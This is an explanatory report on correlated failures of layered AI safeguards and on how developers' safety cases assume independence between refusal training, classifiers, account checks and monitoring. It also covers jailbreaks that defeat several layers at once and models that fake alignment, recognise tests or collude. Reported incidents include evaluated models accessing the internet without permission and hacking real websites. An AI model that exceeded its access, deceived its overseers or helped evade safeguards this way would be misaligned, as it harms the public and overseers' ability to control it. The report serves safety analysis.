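# Correlated AI safeguard failures across cyber, biological and persuasion harms

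## What is a correlated failure, and why does it matter for layered safeguards?

A correlated failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The idea comes from engineering, where one flood or design error can disable several safety systems at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable language models rarely rely on a single safeguard. They use several, and argue that a person who wants help with a serious crime would have to get past all of them. That argument is weaker if the safeguards tend to fail together.

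Safeguard failures can also be correlated across kinds of harm. Developers test separately whether a model will help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful persuasion, but the same model answers all three kinds of request. If a single weakness in the model affects all three, treating the test results as independent may count the same evidence more than once.

### How a language model learns to refuse

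A large language model generates text from patterns in its training data. It consists of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in an artificial neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no reliable tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

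The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can serve almost any purpose. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. To shape behaviour, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Refusal training uses these methods to make the model likely to decline harmful requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them.

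Refusal training leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a model usually acquires most of its capabilities during pre-training, and that later alignment work mainly elicits and streamlines them. A jailbreak exploits this with an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may also be able to remove its refusals, and fine-tuning on one narrow subject sometimes produces misbehaviour in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

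### The layers around a deployed model

Because refusals are imperfect, developers add other safeguards, each called a layer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a current example. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

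OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's layers of protection against cyber misuse. The innermost layer is refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs safety classifiers around the model. The most common kind, a guard classifier, is a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, a type of probe. Probes are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity as input instead of its words. Finally, OpenAI uses offline detection to find abuse outside the live exchange, so that it can act against the people responsible.

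Account checks are another layer. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and initially reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme.

These layers are not fully separate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. Part of the account check therefore depends on the refusal layer. A jailbreak that defeated all refusals might also defeat the stricter setting, though account monitoring would remain.

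Other safeguards exist outside the company. Bengio and colleagues mention controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, and measures that help society withstand an attack, such as stronger critical infrastructure. A jailbreak has no effect on a reagent supplier's checks, but because those checks offer no protection against a propaganda campaign, the outer layers differ a good deal between kinds of harm.

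A single event can remove several layers of safeguards from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on a private computer avoids the developer's account checks, guard classifiers and monitoring. Only the refusal training remains, and that person can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model.

### Why developers assess cyber, biological and persuasion harms separately

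A harm domain is a kind of serious misuse or misbehaviour that developers assess separately. The concern with cyberattacks is that a model could let unskilled attackers do what once took experts, or let experts do far more damage. Biological weapons usually fall under the wider heading of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Harmful persuasion, which most official documents call manipulation, includes influence operations and election interference.

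Regulation is one reason for the separation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the code and a California law. The framework defines each of the four risks separately.

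The domains also require different measurements. OpenAI grades cyber capability largely by what a model can do to defended computer systems, and CBRN capability by how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The middle CBRN tier, for instance, requires that a model give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company has no such tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

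Persuasion has also received less attention across the industry. Bengio and colleagues compared twelve companies' safety frameworks from late 2025. Most covered biological and cyber risks, but only those of Google, NVIDIA and G42 listed manipulation or persuasion. Any comparison across the three domains therefore has less evidence to draw on for persuasion.

Assessing cyber, biological and persuasion harms separately makes sense for capabilities but is harder to justify for safeguards. A model may be expert at breaking into networks and mediocre at virology, but its refusals in all three areas depend on the same weights, and one company often writes the policies and chooses the training data for all of them.

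### Defence in depth and the slices of cheese

Developers can combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave.

When no single safeguard is good enough, the case for defence in depth is that several layers can be used together, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, none of which works perfectly alone. Their glossary defines the strategy as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". The strategy depends heavily on that independence, which a developer would have to measure.

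Defence in depth is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper on accidents in medicine and industry, treats each defence as a slice with holes that continually open, shut and move. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, applies the picture to surgery on the wrong side of the body. Its slices include a convention for marking sides on X-ray images, a rule that someone signs the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a later check against the medical record.

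The Swiss cheese model suits misuse less well than accidents. Perneger (2005) observed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Someone using a jailbreak searches for the place where the holes in the safeguards line up, can try again after each failure, and can reuse a successful route until the developer closes it.

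Reason attributed accidents to more than luck. He wrote that mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns, and he traced lasting holes in defences to "latent conditions", decisions by designers and managers that can lie dormant for years. He also described how the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. Even if those systems had been excellent and separately engineered, the same crew would still have disabled them.

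### One in a thousand or one in ten

The argument for layering safeguards depends on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose three layers guard against a certain kind of harmful request: refusal training, a guard classifier and an account check. Each misses one request in ten. If an attacker sends a thousand, refusal training misses 100. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't change the others' chances of missing, the classifier misses 10 of those 100 and the account check misses 1 of those 10, so one request in a thousand gets through.

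Now suppose the same hundred requests get past all three layers. That is one request in ten, and the second and third layers have stopped nothing that the first layer missed.

Testing each layer separately could not distinguish these two situations. The marginal failure rate, measured on one layer alone, is 10% for every layer in both. The joint failure rate, which is how often all the layers fail on the same request, differs by a factor of one hundred. Results can also fall in between. If half of the requests that get past one layer also get past the next, 25 in a thousand succeed. Layers can even do better than they would if their failures were independent, because no request gets through if every request that one layer misses is caught by another.

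Dung and Mai give a more extreme version, comparing one technique that fails one time in a hundred with a stack of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten are independent, multiplying their failure rates gives a one in ten billion chance that all of them fail together. If they are perfectly correlated, the stack fails one time in ten, which is worse than the single technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the multiplication as a claim that one can compute and, if the layers are not independent, correct.

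*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for AI guardrails, lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons that layers fail together. Layers that share none of these can still fail together when a request is hard to judge. For example, a request that looks just like legitimate security work may fool both a refusal-trained model and an unrelated classifier.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see which vulnerabilities the techniques share. Human feedback was vulnerable to five of the conditions. Two related techniques, feedback from another AI and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, were vulnerable to the same five and one more. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Editing a model's internal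 representations was vulnerable to only two conditions, both of which also affected human feedback. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It relies on reasoning instead of experiments, so it identifies where overlap is plausible but doesn't measure it.

### Three kinds of dependence

Failures can depend on one another between layers, between domains or between models, and each kind of dependence changes a different number.

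Dependence between layers occurs within a single domain. If a cyber request that gets past refusal training is also unusually likely to get past the guard classifier, the risk in the cyber domain rises from one in a thousand towards one in ten. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes between layers that are vulnerable on the same harmful behaviours when an attacker targets each one separately and layers that fail on the same prompt. Measuring failures on the same prompt is closer to real use, because every layer in a deployed stack receives the same prompt.

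Dependence between domains means that whether a single layer fails in one domain is related to whether it fails in the others. The table compares two cases for a hypothetical new jailbreak technique that has a one-in-ten chance of defeating refusal training in each of the three domains. In the first case, success in one domain is unrelated to success in the others. In the second, the technique works in all three domains or in none.

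| Chance that the technique works | Domains independent | Domains fail together |
|---|---|---|
| in the cyber domain | 10% | 10% |
| in at least one domain | 27.1% | 10% |
| in all three domains | 0.1% | 10% |

A specialist who looks only at cyberattacks, biology or persuasion sees the same risk in both columns. Failure in at least one domain is less likely when the domains fail together, but the failures then happen all at once, which is worse for anyone who has to respond. Such a link would also change the value of a test, because a jailbreak found in the cyber domain would be a warning about biology.

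Both kinds of dependence can occur together. In the worst case, one technique defeats every layer in every domain, so nine seemingly separate protections are no more effective than one.

Dependence between models matters when a developer uses one model to check another, or when a user refused by one company's model tries a competitor's. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises other measurements showing that models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong, and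 that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing one another. Shared components are one likely cause, a link that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) credits to earlier research. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, so it gives a reason to doubt that a second vendor's model is an independent guard but does not show how often two guards would miss the same attack.

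Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is a marginal rate for one layer in one domain. We can't tell from it whether OpenAI's classifiers would catch the other 8.5% of requests, whether the same jailbreaks would work for a biological request, or whether they would work on another company's model. The central question is whether failures are correlated across layers, domains and companies' models in practice, and how strongly.

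## Where do published AI safety arguments rely on independence?

Most published AI safety arguments are qualitative, and few multiply the failure rates of separate layers. They rely on independence through the expectation that each layer will catch what the last one missed, or through separate assessments of each harm domain.

Among published safety arguments, the International AI Safety Report relies on independence most explicitly. Its 2025 edition recommended independent and overlapping layers, and the 2026 edition keeps the word "independent" in its glossary. Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth a core principle of risk management, but add that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The argument is qualitative and makes independence part of the definition of defence in depth, so a company can adopt the term without anyone having checked whether its layers are independent.

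*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, has a more modest requirement. Layers should use "partially independent" observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat all of them. This is easier to check because an engineer can inspect a design for parts that the layers share.

### Anthropic's layers against misuse

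In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for safeguards against the misuse of its models for CBRN weapons. The plan, which is on Anthropic's safety policy web page (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the answers, and detection of jailbreaks after they happen. Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that got past the earlier ones, so the argument relies on the layers failing independently, or close to it.

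The plan links the layers in several ways. In one possible version, a small Claude model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger Claude model, so the monitors would come from the same family as the model they monitor. Anthropic also intended to update the real-time classifiers with what the monitors found. That would fix known weaknesses faster, but a jailbreak the monitors missed would reach the classifiers' training data only if another source, such as a red team or a bug bounty, found it. Anthropic planned more careful vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who needed looser settings, so one layer would replace another instead of adding to it.

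A later plan covers ASL-3, the level of protection Anthropic uses for models that might help people make such weapons. In it, Anthropic says it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions within a domain "despite the safeguards in place". A technique that gets past the model's refusals but is caught by a classifier doesn't count. Anthropic is therefore looking for joint failures of its layers within one domain. The definition doesn't cover whether the same technique would also work for cyberattacks.

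Sometimes a safeguard layer is not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Any failure rate calculated for the full set of safeguards would have been wrong for those conversations, even if the layers were independent.

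### One fact under several claims

Anthropic also publishes arguments that misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, is unlikely to make its models cause a catastrophe. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gathered general evidence about Claude Opus 4 from capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring, then applied it to separate pathways to harm. Sam Bowman reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways, explaining how the evidence combined into an argument that the risk was low.

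Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways, including the model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping with its own weights. This organises the evidence efficiently, but a flaw in a shared set of tests would affect every rating that draws on it. Eight low ratings based on the same tests therefore shouldn't be counted as eight separate confirmations.

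Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular Risk Reports, which the company introduced to quantify risk. The August 2026 report comes closest to a calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic treats each risk as the product of three factors: the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic rates these factors by judgement, using terms such as "low" and "very low".

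This multiplication doesn't require independence if Anthropic estimates each factor assuming that the earlier events have happened. This is hard for the last factor. If a model has a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, Anthropic's tests must already have missed it, so monitors that look for similar signs may well miss it too. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Anthropic's view that the company would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

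Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and act against their developers without leaving signs that the developers' checks would detect. The table sets out the argument as a claim tree whose top-level conclusion is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. Each row is a branch that supports this conclusion, and the last column marks where the reasoning depends on models lacking covert capabilities.

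| Branch | What Anthropic claims | Depends on the absence of covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment already known | Expected harm is low | Partly: known misbehaviour might hide something worse |
| Unknown misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely | Yes: earlier, similar models would have shown it |
| Unknown misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Yes: a weaker form of the same reasoning |
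| Limiting harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely | Yes: repeated attempts would expose the model |
| Limiting harm from unknown, widespread misalignment | Somewhat likely | Yes: someone would have to notice it first |
| Choice of pathways | The eight pathways are sufficient | Not directly |
| Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Risk is low | Not directly |

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false. That makes the August report a rare case of a developer naming the shared cause in its own safety argument. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview relied on a similar premise, that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it.

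The evidence for the first claim is that Anthropic's models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise when it is being tested. A lack of covert capabilities protects a developer only if somebody examines the records, and he is less confident that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour that wasn't hidden. By his account, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

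In a post on its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic argues that they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It adds that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. To support that argument, a developer needs to know how the model behaves after containment fails, which may differ from its average behavior.

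Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims alone would have supported "very low", but the company chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. This allowance covers the whole argument and doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the first claim possibly being wrong.

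### Judgement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI leaves a committee to weigh the combined evidence about a model's safeguards. In its 2025 update to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and how the company verified them, in line with its "principle of defense in depth". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs and assesses the risk that remains once they are in place. The argument is qualitative, so any allowance for layers failing together has to come from the group's judgement.

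Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI expected ordinary defence in depth to be enough for threats it rates "High", and probably for "Critical" ones as well. The objection about "Critical" threats has become more pressing since OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

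Google DeepMind (2025) also takes a qualitative approach, describing "holistic assessments" in which it identifies risks, analyses a model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* applied this process to each risk domain. Assessing domains one at a time assumes they are independent only if someone then treats several favourable verdicts as separate pieces of evidence that the same model's safeguards are sound.

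The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, reports that the framework's 2026 edition, version 3.1, merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. It also criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Seven techniques and the conditions that defeat them

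A committee that wanted to allow for shared failures would first need to know where to expect them. Dung and Mai tried to work this out by comparing seven alignment techniques. They knew of no earlier study devoted to the question.

Three of the techniques are human feedback, AI feedback based on written principles, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. The last technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

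Dung and Mai reasoned from how each technique works to decide which conditions would undermine it. For example, they judged human feedback vulnerable to very high capabilities because it works only while people can evaluate the answers. Researchers had already produced emergent misalignment in models trained with human feedback, which showed that the technique does not prevent it. Dung and Mai had no such direct evidence for AI feedback, but they reasoned that it would plausibly fail in the same way because it gives a model similar signals through the same kind of training.

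The table gives the verdicts from Dung and Mai's own summary table, with the most widely shared condition first.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises dangerously from its alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
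| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share many weaknesses, but they are also the cheapest to add to current training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but are so costly that developers may not use them. Dung and Mai are most interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table the two share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. They know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, so this combination remains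 untested.

They conclude that a technique that fails in different conditions from the others can be a higher research priority than a more reliable technique that fails in the same ones. They also argue that developers should proceed more cautiously if the failures of all their techniques are highly correlated.

Dung and Mai rely on reasoning alone, and they count any condition that brings a "non-negligible chance" of failure as a failure mode. Two techniques can therefore share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is, and some of their verdicts are unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

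Dung and Mai also deliberately left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which they consider promising because these measures differ so much from the seven techniques. Their result therefore applies mainly to the inner layer of a deployed system, and it provides little evidence about whether a guard classifier would catch what refusal training misses. Researchers have since measured this directly.

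### When someone wants the layers to fail together

One objection to analyses like Dung and Mai's is that an intelligent adversary can make otherwise unrelated failures happen together. For example, an attacker might find one trick that gets past refusal training and another that hides a request from a classifier, then use both in the same message. Layers that look independent on ordinary requests could still fail together under such an attack.

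Even when layers fail independently, an attacker without such skill can get through by trying many times. In the earlier example, three layers each miss one request in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Correlation still affects how many attempts an attacker needs. With independent layers, an attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. If the layers always fail together, the attacker needs only seven. A company is much more likely to notice and block an account after hundreds of suspicious requests than after a handful. The calculation gives each attempt the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, so an attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer in both cases.

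Attackers may also be unable to combine tricks that work against separate layers. For example, a code that hides a request from a classifier may be unreadable to the target model too. The objection is therefore strongest where tricks combine easily and attackers can tell which layer stopped them. In those cases, a developer would need to test the whole stack against people trying to defeat all of it, because correlations on ordinary traffic would be a poor guide to failures under attack.

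The model itself could also be the adversary. Dung and Mai partly allow for this by including collusion and early deception in their list. A deceptive model that recognised its tests could behave well in all of them, so several favourable results would have a single cause. This is why Anthropic's argument depends so heavily on the absence of covert capabilities.

### How safety engineers would rebuild the argument

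The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers often cite their use in such industries as a reason to adopt them for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these researchers use the name but leave out many of the methods.

A review of published sketches of AI safety cases found that most work of this kind is qualitative. The review included two sketches from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. One is an argument that a model cannot do serious cyber harm, and the other is an argument that controls around a model would contain it even if it tried to misbehave. The two could share a weakness, because a model that deliberately did badly on capability tests might look unable to cause harm and might also lead its developers to choose controls that were too weak.

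Feakins and colleagues criticise how such cases connect evidence to claims. In the cyber sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object that AI safety cases tend to begin after development is over. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing them by firing birds at them is only one step. An AI developer who argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong leaves out most of its development history. At worst, the result is "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made.

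Their alternative starts with hazards, before anyone builds the model. The developer removes each hazard if possible, and otherwise makes it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A hazard log records all this until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from other industries will work for frontier AI, so the rebuilt safety case would still depend largely on judgement.

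A claim tree illustrates the approach. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch deals with CBRN capabilities and another with deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

The two branches are not fully independent, because both draw on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Feakins and colleagues suggest using it to reduce the CBRN risk that remains after human feedback. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which it cut scheming, a form of deliberate deception, from over 10% to under 1%. If deliberative alignment taught a model only to appear compliant, the evidence for both branches would fail. Deceptive alignment could also cause the CBRN failure, because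 a model that only pretended to comply during training might stop refusing once it was in use.

Two teams writing separate safety cases could each cite deliberative alignment without noticing the overlap. A single hazard log covering the model's whole life would make the overlap easier to spot, since it would list the same training step under both hazards. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize proposals to write a separate safety case for pre-training, saying this would obscure how the steps of development affect one another.

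Their approach deals less well with intelligent adversaries. They note that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, and that attempts to combine the two have run into practical difficulties. Many of the methods they recommend to AI developers therefore come from work on hazards that do not adapt to safeguards.

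## How is common-cause failure calculated?

Safety engineers, mostly in nuclear power and aircraft software, developed methods for calculating how often supposedly separate defences fail together long before large language models existed. Each method corrects the estimate produced by simply multiplying the defences' failure rates, but the methods differ in what a developer must know to use them.

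### Two layers tested on the same requests

If a developer can run two layers on the same set of requests, a single number corrects the multiplication. This number is the correlation coefficient φ (phi). It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same requests, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. For two layers with marginal failure rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure rate is

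p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The joint failure rate is the rate under independence plus a correction for correlation. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the correlation between their failures, φ, is 0.4. The rate under independence is 0.01 and the correction is 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.036, so the joint failure rate is 0.046. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 46 get past both layers instead of 10. The second layer stops 54 of the 100 requests that get past the first, instead of 90. The pair gives about as much protection as 1.3 independent layers.

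The formula is exact, but it can't replace a joint test, because a developer has to count joint failures to find φ. It is more useful for comparing pairs of layers or for checking how much a safety argument would change if its layers were moderately dependent.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out two limits. The formula assumes both layers receive the same input, but deployed layers usually run in sequence, and one may alter the prompt before the next receives it. Also, φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same failure rate. Suppose one layer misses 10% of requests and the other misses 1%. Even if every request that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, φ is only about 0.30. A developer might mistake that for mild dependence, although the weaker layer adds no protection.

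Correlations between pairs of layers also don't determine how often three layers fail together. If three layers each miss 10% of requests and φ is 0.4 for every pair, all three could miss the same request anywhere from 0% to 4.6% of the time.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

A developer who knows only each layer's marginal failure rate can put limits on the joint rate. The joint rate can't exceed the smallest marginal rate, because a request that gets past every layer must get past the best one. For two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂, it also can't be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1. This lower limit matters only when the layers are so weak that their failure rates sum to more than 1. For example, if two layers each miss 70% of requests, at least 40% of requests must get past both.

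Without evidence about dependence between layers, a developer can claim only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the upper limit. If three layers miss 10%, 5% and 1% of requests, multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 20,000, but the upper limit is one in 100.

These limits can also be used to measure dependence without the problem that affects φ. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 means independence and 1 means the joint failure rate is at its upper limit. In the earlier example of layers that miss 10% and 1%, complete overlap scores 1 on this scale, where φ gives 0.30. When two layers have equal failure rates, the scale gives the same number as φ.

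### A cause that disables every layer

Nuclear engineers often use the beta-factor model for equipment such as backup pumps, where one flood or maintenance error could disable every unit. β (beta) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause shared by all the units. If n layers each have a failure rate of p, their joint failure rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With three layers, p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09³, which add up to about 0.0107. If the layers failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 0.001. Sharing a tenth of each layer's failures therefore makes the rate more than ten times as high.

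Adding more layers of the same kind helps little. Ten would still fail together about 1% of the time, because none of them stops the shared cause.

Alotaibi and colleagues use a similar model to calculate how much a second layer can reduce the failure rate. Suppose a shared cause has probability c, and the first layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability a. Adding a second layer, however good, then divides the failure rate by at most 1 + a/c. If c is 0.01 and a is 0.09, the reduction is at most tenfold. If the shared cause is at least as likely as the first layer's own failures, a second layer can at best halve the failure rate.

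One paper is about a system that protects encryption keys in two ways, one based on hard mathematical problems and the other on quantum physics. Both may rely on the same signing key, computer or operator, even though they seem unrelated. In an AI system, a written policy that omits a dangerous topic could be a similar shared weakness if the developer bases several safeguard layers on it.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables either every layer or none, so it can't represent a flaw that affects two layers out of three. US nuclear risk assessments mostly use extensions of the model, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which add parameters for partial failures but need more data.

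### Why hard cases link separate designs

Separately built systems can fail together even without a flood, a shared key or a common policy. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer.

Their model starts with all the programs that teams might have written. For any input x, θ(x) (theta) is the fraction of those programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

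E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying the average failure rates gives only E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and in this model separately written programs fail independently only if it is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose nine-tenths of harmful requests are easy to recognise and get past a typical layer 1% of the time. The other tenth are hard to recognise and get past it 91% of the time. A typical layer then misses 10% of requests overall. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the actual rate is about 8.3%. A request that the first layer misses has a 91% chance of being a hard one, so the second layer will probably miss it too. Adding a third layer would lower the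 joint rate only to 7.5%.

Eckhardt and Lee give a simpler example using coins. Suppose a coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses two such coins under it, each has a 50% chance of landing tails, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

Even programs that rarely fail can fail together often enough to weaken a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs taking a majority vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs. If some inputs were harder than others, to a degree Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect, it would take 17 programs to achieve that rate. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could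 describe such systems, because the chance of a shared failure is likely to vary from one input to the next.

### Designs with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use deliberately different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the joint failure rate is

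E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two systems then fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, suppose half of all harmful requests use a rare language and the other half use obscure technical jargon. Layer A misses 19% of the requests in the rare language and 1% of those in jargon, while layer B does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% of requests overall, but only 0.19% get past both, about a fifth of the 1% that would get past two independent layers.

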